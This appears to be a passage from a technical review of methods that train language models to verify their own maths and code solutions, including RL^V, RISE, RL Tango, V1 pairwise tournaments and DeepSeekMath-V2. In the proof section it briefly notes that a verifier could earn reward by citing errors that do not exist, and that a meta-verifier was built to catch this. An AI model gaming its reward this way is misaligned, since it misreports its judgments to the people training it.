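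Sareen and colleagues also trained a PPO model and used its critic to rank solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. This helped, but less than RL^V did. The critic worked best when they averaged its predictions over the whole solution instead of taking the last one. That is odd, because value and correctness coincide at the last token, so an accurate critic's last prediction should be its best score. The critic was presumably not very accurate there. Because the comparison used an ordinary PPO critic, it doesn't show how RL^V would do against the repaired critics described earlier.

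### Verification as next-token prediction

The kind of verifier that RL^V uses comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, a Google DeepMind project that shares two authors with RL^V. Until then, most verifiers were language models with an extra output that gave a number, trained as classifiers on right and wrong solutions. A generative verifier gives its verdict in words. The prompt contains a problem $x$, a solution $y$ and an instruction $I$ that asks whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes":

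$$s(x, y) = \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

Using the probability of "Yes" instead of the word itself keeps the model's degree of confidence. Two solutions may both get a "Yes", one with probability 0.55 and the other 0.98.

A generative verifier can also write out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with and without this step, and their results matter for RL^V. The version that answers at once did about as well as a classifier or slightly better, while the version that reasons first did much better than either. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20% discount, and a solution gave the total as $8 instead of $16. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier's written checks identified the missing service, and its average score over 32 checks was 0.0015.

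The best-known results in that paper come from the reasoning version. It raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger model. After training only on grade-school problems, it also raised the share of MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. RL^V uses the version that answers at once, so these gains are weak evidence of what to expect from RL^V.

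Zhang and colleagues also gave a reason to think one model could both solve problems and verify solutions. Verifiers became more accurate when their training data included correct solutions to imitate, although too many of these made them worse. Adding written checks to a solver's training data made it more likely that at least one of its samples was right. But these verifiers checked solutions from a fixed model. RL^V trains a policy to check its own answers, and that policy changes with every update.

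### One training step

In the RL^V experiments on long reasoning, each round of sampling generated five solutions to each of 32 problems, or 160 in all. Suppose 120 are correct and 40 are wrong.

The first part of the step is ordinary reinforcement learning, where GRPO or another method computes its usual objective $\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}$ from the rewards.

The second part reuses the same 160 solutions. Each goes into a new prompt with its problem and the question "Is this solution correct? Answer with Yes or No." The right reply is "Yes" for the 120 correct solutions and "No" for the other 40. If training used them in these proportions, a model that always answered "Yes" would be right three times out of four. RL^V therefore repeats examples from the smaller class until both classes are the same size, so each wrong solution appears three times here.

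The model then learns to give the right reply in the same way that it learned to predict text in the first place, by raising the probability of the correct next token. The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y, I)\big],$$

where $c$ is the right reply, "Yes" or "No", and $w$ is the verification weight, which sets how much judging counts relative to solving. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 for a correct solution, the penalty is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. At 0.9 it is only 0.11. One update uses the gradients of both parts. The verification weight starts small and rises steadily until three-quarters of the way through training, as does the learning rate.

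The verifier can also learn from groups that give GRPO no signal, because five wrong solutions to the same problem still provide five training examples labeled "No".

Balancing the classes makes the verifier's score differ from the probability that a solution is correct. In this batch the odds of a correct solution are 3 to 1, and balancing makes them 1 to 1, so a verifier that fits the balanced data perfectly gives odds three times too low. A solution with a 75% chance of being correct scores 0.5, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.75. The order of the solutions stays the same, so the highest-scored answer doesn't change, but a trainer who wanted to use the score as a probability would have to correct it first.

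### Three ways to choose an answer

At test time the model samples $N$ solutions to a problem and then scores each of them. Suppose it samples six, which reach three different answers:

| Answer | Scores of its samples | Number of samples | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting ignores the scores and picks A, the most common answer. Best-of-N picks C, which has the single highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks B.

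Best-of-N can select a correct answer that the model reaches only once, but a single wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly can make it fail. Suppose B is correct. One of the six samples drawn at random is right 33% of the time. Drawing two and keeping the one with the higher score raises this to 47%. With all six it falls to 0%, because C, the wrong answer with the highest score, is then always among the candidates. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the candidates include a correct answer, but also that they include a wrong one the verifier badly overrates. Weighted voting is less vulnerable because a wrong answer has to get high scores repeatedly to win.

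Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores. If a verifier gave every sample in the table about 0.9, answer A would win with a total of about 2.7, just as it does in majority voting. A verifier that accepts nearly every answer therefore adds almost nothing to majority voting. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later project that includes RL^V's first author, argues that scores given to one answer at a time lack a common scale, and that comparing answers in pairs works better.

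### What the headline figures compare

Most of the experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Sareen and colleagues trained it on the MATH dataset, with and without verification, using each of three methods that have no critic: GRPO, VinePPO, and leave-one-out PPO (RLOO with PPO's clipping). They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version with leave-one-out PPO. Training took three hours on four A100 GPUs, with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. All runs had the same amount of time, so training on verification left less time for learning to solve problems.

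The paper gives several headline figures, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Reported gain | Test | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% | MATH | RL^V with parallel sampling against the base method, without a stated number of samples for each |
| 4 points | MATH500 | RL^V against leave-one-out PPO, both with 512 samples |
| 8 to 32 times more efficient | MATH500 | The number of samples that each needs to reach the same accuracy |
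| Over 10% | Physics questions from GPQA | RL^V against leave-one-out PPO, both with weighted voting over 512 samples |
| 1.2 to 1.6 times higher | AIME 2024 | A long-reasoning model trained with RL^V against versions without verification training |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other because they are different comparisons. With 512 samples for both methods, the gap on MATH500 is 4 points. The 20% figure must therefore involve some other number of samples, and perhaps compares many samples with a single one. If so, most of the gain would come from sampling, which the base method can also do. The 4-point figure is the better guide to what verification training adds when both methods draw many samples.

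The efficiency figure is another way to describe the same curves. Accuracy rises slowly once a model has dozens of samples, so a small gap in accuracy corresponds to a large gap in the number of samples. If RL^V is 32 times as efficient, it needs 16 samples to match the base method with 512. For someone who pays for every sample, this saving may matter more than the 4 points.

The verifier also worked on problems unlike those in training. RL^V beat leave-one-out PPO on MATH², a harder benchmark whose problems each combine two skills from MATH, and on the physics questions in GPQA. The physics result is more surprising because the model's verification training covered only mathematics.

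These comparisons mix two effects, since RL^V changes both the solver and the verifier. Sareen and colleagues separated them by using the RL^V verifier to score samples from the original Qwen model, before any reinforcement learning. Weighted voting with these scores was 5 points more accurate than majority voting. Both methods used solutions from the same unchanged solver, so the verifier must have produced the whole difference.

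In that experiment, the original model solved 34.1% of problems with a single sample, while the RL^V model solved 58.6%. When the RL^V verifier selected from enough of the original model's samples, the original model came close to the trained one. This fits DeepSeek's earlier finding that GRPO mostly made a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. The verifier also worked despite having trained on a different policy's answers. Such transfer is easier for a verifier that judges correctness than for a critic tied to one policy.

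### How strong was the baseline?

In the main comparison, the base method also uses weighted voting. Its own model produces the scores by answering the same "Yes" or "No" question, but without having been trained on it. Sareen and colleagues had this model answer without reasoning first, because the RL^V verifier does the same.

That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also makes the judge very weak. At the lowest verification weight, verifiers were right about 50% of the time on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions, which is no better than chance. Weighted voting with such a judge should perform much like majority voting. The 4-point gain is therefore best understood as an improvement over majority voting, and it does not show that RL^V would beat a model that takes time to check its work.

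A reasoning judge takes far more compute, however. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) allowed each written check twice as many tokens as a solution, so a solution with 32 checks can take 65 times as much compute as the solution alone. Earlier work had compared methods at the same number of solutions and left out the compute used for checks. When Singhi and colleagues compared methods by total compute on MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter model with a trained reasoning verifier needed 8 times as much as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. The verifier was more useful on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled majority voting's best result, though with 256 times the compute.

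RL^V's efficiency figures also count only samples, leaving out the computation used to verify them. This matters less here because the verifier writes just one token. It still has to read the solution, which takes about as many arithmetic operations as writing it did, unless the program reuses stored results. At worst, this doubles the arithmetic for each sample. It adds much less to the running time, because a model can read all the tokens of a solution in parallel but has to write them one after another. The untrained judge also has to read each solution. An efficiency gain of 8 to 32 times would therefore mostly remain, even compared with majority voting, which requires no such reading.

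RL^V is a useful middle ground between plain voting and a reasoning verifier. Voting takes little compute but can't recover a correct answer that few samples reach. A reasoning verifier can, but it often takes more compute than drawing more samples. The experiments don't compare RL^V with a reasoning verifier at equal compute, which would show where RL^V stops being the better choice.

### Solving and judging with the same weights

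Training one model both to reason and to verify its answers could make it worse at both. Sareen and colleagues tested this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the details.

The paper first compares the generative verifier with an extra output, or head, on the same model that scores each solution and is trained by either classification or regression. With either kind of head, the model was worse than RL^V at both judging solutions and solving problems. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a new head starts with random weights, so its early errors send large, uninformative gradients into the part of the network it shares with the solver. The generative verifier may avoid this because it answers "Yes" or "No", words that already have a meaning for the model before training starts.

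A separate verifier trained on the solutions saved from the same RL run was about as accurate as the joint one, so sharing weights in RL^V did little harm to the verifier. A team that has finished an ordinary GRPO run can therefore also train a verifier on its saved solutions and expect similar accuracy. The advantage of joint training is that it avoids the memory and extra training run that a second model needs.

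With GRPO, as the verification weight $w$ increased, the verifier's accuracy rose from about 50% to about 80%, but the share of problems that the model solved with a single sample fell from about 54% to about 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, the verifier improved by about as much, while the solver did best at a weight of around 1 and declined slightly at higher weights.

The paper doesn't explain why the two methods differ. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably isn't the cause, because with rewards of 1 and 0 it makes the advantages larger, so a given verification weight should have less relative influence and do less damage. Until someone finds the cause, anyone who adds verification to GRPO has to watch the solver's accuracy closely.

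How much the loss matters depends on how many answers people sample from the model. A fall from 54% to 35% is severe for someone who samples only one, but someone who samples hundreds may lose much less. In the experiment with the original Qwen model, a solver at 34% nearly matched one at 59% when a good verifier chose among its answers.

With leave-one-out PPO, the models trained to verify also solved more problems with a single sample than those trained only to solve, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This transfer is the paper's most interesting claim, since it would mean that training a model to verify is useful even if its verification is never used. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) later argued for the same effect with a different method, which rewards a model for correct judgments. The results with GRPO show that training to verify does not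 always produce this effect.

When a verifier is 80% accurate, the solutions it accepts are less likely to be correct on harder problems, where verification is most needed, because more of the solutions it checks are wrong. Suppose the verifier is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions. If the solver gets half of its answers right, 80% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the solver gets only 10% right, the verifier accepts 8 correct and 18 wrong solutions out of every 100, so fewer than a third of the accepted solutions are correct.

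A verifier can also score high on accuracy by judging only how hard a problem is. Suppose a test set has as many easy problems as hard ones, and the solver gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A verifier that ignored the solution and answered "Yes" to every easy problem and "No" to every hard one would be right 90% of the time, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem. RL^V's training allows this shortcut because it balances right and wrong solutions over a whole batch, not within each problem. The 5-point gain over majority voting is better evidence than the accuracy figure. It shows that the verifier learned more than problem difficulty, because picking an answer requires distinguishing between solutions to the same problem.

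### Long reasoning and 30 problems

A model can use more compute on a problem by sampling many answers or by reasoning for longer. To test whether RL^V helps a model that does both, Sareen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. They used GRPO with and without verification and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024.

To control the length of the reasoning, the program cut each response that approached its limit back to the last complete sentence, added a marker that ends the reasoning, and let the model state its answer in the remaining tokens. The version trained to verify did best at every length, and its lead was clearest at longer lengths and with more samples.

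The verifier's score could also determine how long the model reasoned. The model first answered with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If the winning answer's verification score fell below a set threshold, the program raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and then to 4,096, so harder problems got more time. Accuracy rose steadily as the average length increased. This resembles how Sutskever hoped to use a value function, since the verifier can detect that an attempt is going badly before the model uses its full token budget. But the verifier acts only between complete attempts, and using it this way doesn't change what the model learns.

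The size of the gain is hard to judge. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if a model trained with plain GRPO solved 10, a result 1.2 times as high would be 12 and one 1.6 times as high would be 16. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of single-sample scores was 5 to 15 points across their three benchmarks, and was largest on the small ones. They also retested several models that other teams had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and found that all the improvements on AIME 2024 were within the original model's range of variation.

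Sareen and colleagues combined 64 samples for each problem, which removes some of this noise. The 30 problems could still happen to suit one model, or a second training run could turn out differently, and the paper reports no repeated runs. For each model, the researchers also picked whichever selection rule scored highest on these same problems. That was fair to plain GRPO, whose untrained judge made best-of-N a poor choice, but it makes every score a little higher than it would be on new problems.

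The paper is inconsistent about which rule works best for long reasoning. Its main text recommends weighted voting for both kinds of model, but an appendix reports that best-of-N worked best for the long-reasoning model trained to verify. The advice is clear only for short answers, where weighted voting beat both alternatives with 8 or more samples.

The adaptive test also used low token limits for such a model. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that published results for R1-Distill-1.5B allow up to 32,768 tokens, eight times the highest limit in the adaptive test. A model with room to check its own work while reasoning may gain less from a verifier that reads the solution once and answers immediately. Sareen and colleagues expect large savings from adaptive limits at 32,000 tokens but did not test this.

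The evidence on larger models is also thin, because the paper covers only two sizes from one family of mathematics models. With 256 samples, the 7-billion-parameter model improved about as consistently as the smaller one, and its trained verifier was much more accurate than the untrained judge on both MATH500 and AIME 2024.

### The verdict never reaches the advantage

The title *Putting the Value Back in RL* suggests that RL^V restores what GRPO removed. It restores only part of it, as the gradient of the combined objective shows. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, a solution $y$ with reward $R$ and advantage $A$ contributes

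$$\underbrace{A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{solving}} \;+\; w\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y, I)}_{\text{judging}}.$$

The first term does not include the verifier's score $s(x,y)$. GRPO^V therefore gives every token in a response the same advantage $A$, as plain GRPO does, even if the verifier has learned to recognize the step that went wrong. Learning to verify can affect solving only indirectly, because the second term changes weights that both tasks use.

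VinePPO^V, the third version, does give different credit to different steps, but it computes that credit from VinePPO's sampled continuations, without using the verifier.

RL^V therefore replaces only one of the critic's three functions, and only for finished answers. It provides no baseline and does not assign credit within a response. This is reasonable for a team that plans to sample many answers, since the verifier adds little overhead and the group already supplies a baseline. It does not help with long agent tasks, where uniform credit should be most harmful. The training data also contains no partial solutions, so the model never learns to judge them.

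## Later designs for training generation and verification together

Later projects also train generation and verification together, as RL^V does, but they change how the model learns to verify and what it verifies. Some also use the model's verdicts when training it to generate solutions, which RL^V does not.

### Written verdicts that earn a reward

RL^V's verifier has to give its verdict without first writing out any checks. RISE, the method introduced in *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), has the model write a critique first and uses reinforcement learning to reward a correct verdict.

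In each round, the model solves a batch of problems, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is not in the required format. The model then receives some of its own solutions along with the scoring rules, critiques each solution, and predicts its score. The program rewards predictions that match the real score. Each update trains the model on both solutions and critiques, with one verification prompt for every eight solving prompts.

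RISE does not do without a value function. It uses PPO with λ at 1, and a single critic predicts the rewards for both tasks. The experiments therefore test whether verification training adds anything to a run that already has a critic. They compare RISE with the same PPO training without the verification task, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved, PPO | Problems solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, PPO | Correct verdicts, RISE |
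|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

The model became far better at judging and only slightly better at solving. Even the improvement in judging is smaller than it looks, because most of the solutions are wrong. The smallest RISE model solves 24.4% of the problems, so a judge that rejected everything would be right up to 75.6% of the time. That upper bound is slightly above RISE's accuracy, though the exact figure is lower because badly formatted answers need a different score. The model did learn more than to reject everything, since on MATH500 it solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, which is better than always accepting or always rejecting would have done. On AIME 2024, it solved only 2.9% of the problems and judged 85% of its solutions correctly,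 but always rejecting would probably have done better.

The gains were small when the model's verdicts were used to choose between answers, which is a harder test of a verifier. With four samples per problem, weighting votes by the model's own verdicts beat majority voting by 0.2 points for the 3B model and 1.9 points for the 7B model.

RISE's verifier also depended on training with fresh solutions. When Liu and colleagues instead used solutions from the final policy of an ordinary PPO run, the model solved problems about as well but judged solutions much worse. Sareen and colleagues had found that a separate verifier trained on saved solutions did about as well as the joint one, possibly because those solutions came from the same run as the answers it later judged.

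### Step verdicts in the advantage

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can evaluate each step as well as the final answer. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses these evaluations to vary the credit each step receives.

Tango has two separate models. The solver starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The verifier trains alone for 40 steps, then gets one update for every three solver updates.

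The verifier labels each step of a solution correct or incorrect, then gives a final verdict. Its reward depends on whether that verdict is correct and whether the output follows the required format, so nobody has to label individual steps for training. This reward is meant to teach the verifier to find faulty steps, because finding them helps it reach the correct verdict.

If a solution has $K$ steps, each step earns the solver $+1/K$ or $-1/K$. Tango normalizes these step rewards across the group, as GRPO does with the rewards for answers. A token's step credit is the sum of the normalized rewards $\tilde r_k$ for its own step and all later ones. The full advantage mixes this credit with GRPO's usual one:

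$$\hat A_t = (1-\eta)\,\hat A^{\text{answer}} + \eta \sum_{k \ge k(t)} \tilde r_k,$$

where $k(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$. With GRPO, the weight $\eta$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001 during training, to limit the harm if the solver learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

Take the failed algebra solution from earlier, and suppose the verifier accepts its first two steps and rejects the last two. If the group's step rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the credits are:

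| Step | Verdict | Step credit | Advantage at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | Correct | 0 | −0.9 |
| 2. Restates it | Correct | −1 | −1.0 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | Incorrect | −2 | −1.1 |
| 4. States the result | Incorrect | −1 | −1.0 |

The error gets the most blame, but the correct first step gets nearly as much. The differences can be larger in long solutions, where the sums cover more steps, and they shrink as $\eta$ falls.

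Tango's results are surprisingly good given how little the verdicts change the credit. On five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 37.0% alone and 46.1% with Tango. The gains with RLOO and with REINFORCE++, another method without a critic, were just as large. GRPO's average on four kinds of task outside mathematics, including logic puzzles and questions about tables, rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled, but each model answered the 30 problems only once, so the gain was from three correct answers to six. The rise on MATH500 from 74.6% to 81.4% is more convincing.

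Part of Tango's gain may come from extra compute. Tango needed 60 solver updates to match what GRPO reached in 200, but it also generated a written check of every solution and trained a second model. Zha and colleagues did not give GRPO the same total compute.

A smaller experiment suggests that the step verdicts do affect learning. A solver and a verifier, each with 1.5 billion parameters, worked on the toy task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can check every step. When the researchers froze the untrained verifier, the solver made no progress for 20 training steps and ended up worse than with plain GRPO, which uses no step verdicts. When they froze the solver instead, the verifier soon stopped improving.

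Tango's trained verifier learned to find errors. It scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first mistake, while the best process reward model of similar size in the comparison scored 42.1. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. The verifier's lead came from the two sets of olympiad-level problems. On grade-school problems, it scored 53.1 and the other model scored 70.8.

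Tango did not use its verifier to choose among several answers, so its results say nothing about gains at test time.

### Judging answers in pairs

A verifier that scores answers one at a time often gives many of them the same high score. In one programming problem from Singh and colleagues' *V1*, the model gave 12 of its 16 solutions the maximum score of 10. In another, the only correct solution got 8 and a wrong one got 10. V1 instead has the model compare two solutions at a time.

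Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so V1 runs a tournament instead. For each pair, the model reads both solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates each from 1 to 10, and the solution with the higher rating wins. V1 ranks solutions by their weighted win rate. Each comparison's weight is proportional to the gap between the two ratings, with a small minimum. If a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its win rate is 6/7, or 86%.

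The tournament first compares each solution with at least two others. It then repeatedly pairs solutions with similar standings, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons give the most information about the order. For 16 solutions, it uses between 16 and 48 comparisons.

Comparing solutions in pairs helps even without new training. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% when it chose among 16 solutions by scoring each one separately and 73.3% when it used a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The tournament required more input text, but it also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with pairwise comparisons and about 33% with separate scores. The benefit seems to come from comparing solutions more than from how the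 pairs are chosen, since random pairings reached 72.5% on one benchmark and the tournament reached 76.3%.

In a test on real software bugs, the model comparing patches in pairs sometimes preferred a complicated patch that looked thorough to a simple one that worked. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% of the bugs with pairwise selection, 28.3% when it scored each patch separately, and 26.3% when it submitted its first attempt.

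The training method, V1-PairRL, uses one set of weights for both tasks and adds their objectives together, with a verification weight of 1. For two solutions A and B, the verifier's ratings become numbers $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1. With $c_i$ equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|v_i - c_i| \le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1 - |v_i - c_i|\big).$$

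If the model rates a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3, the first rating earns 0.9 and the second earns nothing because it is more than 0.2 from the truth. The reward is the average, 0.45. The cut-off discourages the model from rating everything in the middle. Despite the method's name, the reward is calculated separately for each rating and does not depend on which is higher. The comparison matters only because the model sees both solutions when it rates them.

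Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning used eight solutions per problem, while PairRL used four solutions and four judgments. Although PairRL trained on half as many solutions, its model's single-sample accuracy was higher by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. It also did better when both models used the same tournament to choose among 16 solutions. As with RISE, training on solutions generated during training worked better than using solutions collected beforehand.

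The experiments also include PointRL, which trains the same way but rates one solution at a time. After choosing among 16 solutions, PairRL beat PointRL by 6.5 and 6.8 points on the two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 7.3 points on CodeContests. But PairRL was already about 6 points ahead on CodeContests with a single sample, so most of that gap came from better solutions rather than better selection.

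PointRL's weaker results are only indirect evidence against RL^V. PointRL uses reinforcement learning to learn ratings from 1 to 10, whereas RL^V learns to answer "Yes" or "No" from labeled examples. PointRL also selects the single highest-scored program. RL^V did best with weighted voting on short mathematics answers, and programs rarely match closely enough for such voting.

In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Singh and colleagues extend the results to mathematics and to tasks without a checkable answer. They report test-time gains of 3.8 to 10 points over ordinary reinforcement learning and over joint training on single scores.

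### Verification as practice for solving

In both RISE and V1, a model trained to judge also solved somewhat more problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this effect in isolation by rewarding only the judging. The model still writes solutions but gets no reward for correct ones.

At each step the model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems. The researchers discard problems where every solution is wrong, then select 128 solutions from varied problems, half correct and half wrong. The model judges these, and GRPO rewards correct judgments. The table compares 1,000 steps of this training with 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

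| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers did as well on average as models given ordinary training in solving problems, and their answers were shorter. This is less impressive because ordinary training seems to have achieved little. With majority voting over 32 samples, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before training, 54.2% after learning to solve and 55.2% after learning to judge. The 7B model scored 70.9% on MATH500 after ordinary training, yet Liu and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same model with no further training. The two teams sampled at different temperatures, so the figures aren't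 strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary training was a weak baseline.

A test of error correction gives better evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then had each model continue the solutions. The model trained to judge solutions recovered from these mistakes clearly more often than the untrained model, while ordinary training helped only slightly. This suggests that practice at judging finished solutions can help a model detect errors in unfinished ones.

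The same experiments compared two ways of combining solving and judging. Mixed training, which puts both tasks into every update as RL^V and RISE do, raised the average from 20.2% to 21.1% on the 1.5B model, made no difference on the 3B model, and lowered it from 38.9% to 37.2% on the 7B model. Alternating between periods of solving and judging did better at every size, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. The comparison controlled for the number of steps but not for compute. RL^V's solver also got worse under GRPO when the verification weight was high, and separating the updates might have reduced this conflict between the tasks.

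At test time the verdicts again added little. For the 1.5B model trained to judge, they improved on majority voting by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva. They added 3.4 points on AIME 2025, which corresponds to one problem.

### Feedback that the solver can use

A solver can learn from a correct verdict that its solution is wrong, but not what the mistake is. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a verifier to explain the mistake. Final answers can't supply labels for explanations, so the researchers give a copy of the verifier the reference solution for comparison. The copy can then often locate an error that it would otherwise miss.

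The verifier then writes its own feedback without the reference, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the informed copy at each point in the text. A second term in the training objective rewards correct verdicts. Unlike a privileged critic, this verifier can work without the reference after training.

At test time, the solver writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong. The solver then revises rejected solutions, for up to 20 rounds. The main tests used Qwen3-8B as both solver and verifier, on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. On the easier half of these problems, which it solved at least once in 32 attempts, final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in its trial attempts, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

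Rewarding only the verdict, as RISE does, helped much less in this loop. To measure how much the explanations matter, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the correct one. The untrained verifier's explanations then added 5.2 points over telling the solver only that it was wrong, and the trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2.

The verifier can also help train the solver. The researchers took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it inside the revision loop, with the verifier frozen. The reward still depended only on whether the last answer was correct. The verifier's text influenced training because the solver read it, but a mistaken verdict could not directly produce a reward.

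After this training, the solver also did better on its first attempts, which it makes before seeing any feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier half of the problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder half. Adding the same amount of ordinary training instead brought no gain.

About four-fifths of this improvement came from practice at revising after criticism, which did not require a trained verifier. First-attempt accuracy over both halves rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the solver gave itself feedback during training, and to 31.2% when the trained verifier gave the feedback. Better feedback mattered more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained verifier and 39.4% without it.

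### Proofs, where no program can check the answer

In all the designs described so far, a program or an answer key decides which solutions are correct. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no final number to compare with a key, so a verifier has to supply the reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, using GRPO throughout.

Mathematicians first scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, or 0 for fatally flawed. A verifier then learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the mathematicians' score $s$. For predicting $s'$, the verifier received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$.

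This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that don't exist. The team therefore used expert-graded analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems an analysis lists are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of the scores. But the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so an independent check would be more convincing.

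The proof writer then trained with the verifier's score as its reward. It proved a poor judge of its own work, often declaring a proof correct when the verifier easily found faults. So the researchers made it add a self-analysis to each proof and included that in the reward:

$$R = 0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{analysis}}.$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high only if the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the analysis sound. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate analysis receives 1, so the model maximizes its reward by finding and fixing faults before finishing.

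In each round, the verifier was trained first, and the proof writer started from a copy of its weights. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined proof writing and verification. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the team collected many analyses of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded error reports. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

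The same final model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs, checks each 64 times, and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that a learned verifier can replace the answer key, but they don't separate the effect of the self-analysis reward from that of the verifier or the large search.

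*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the self-analysis reward is not essential. Its system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, largely follows DeepSeek's reward design but sets the weight on self-analysis to zero. It also divides the work among three versions of the model: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning to write proofs, and one trained by imitation to write, revise and check them. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The report doesn't compare training with and without the self-analysis reward, so the reward might still have helped.

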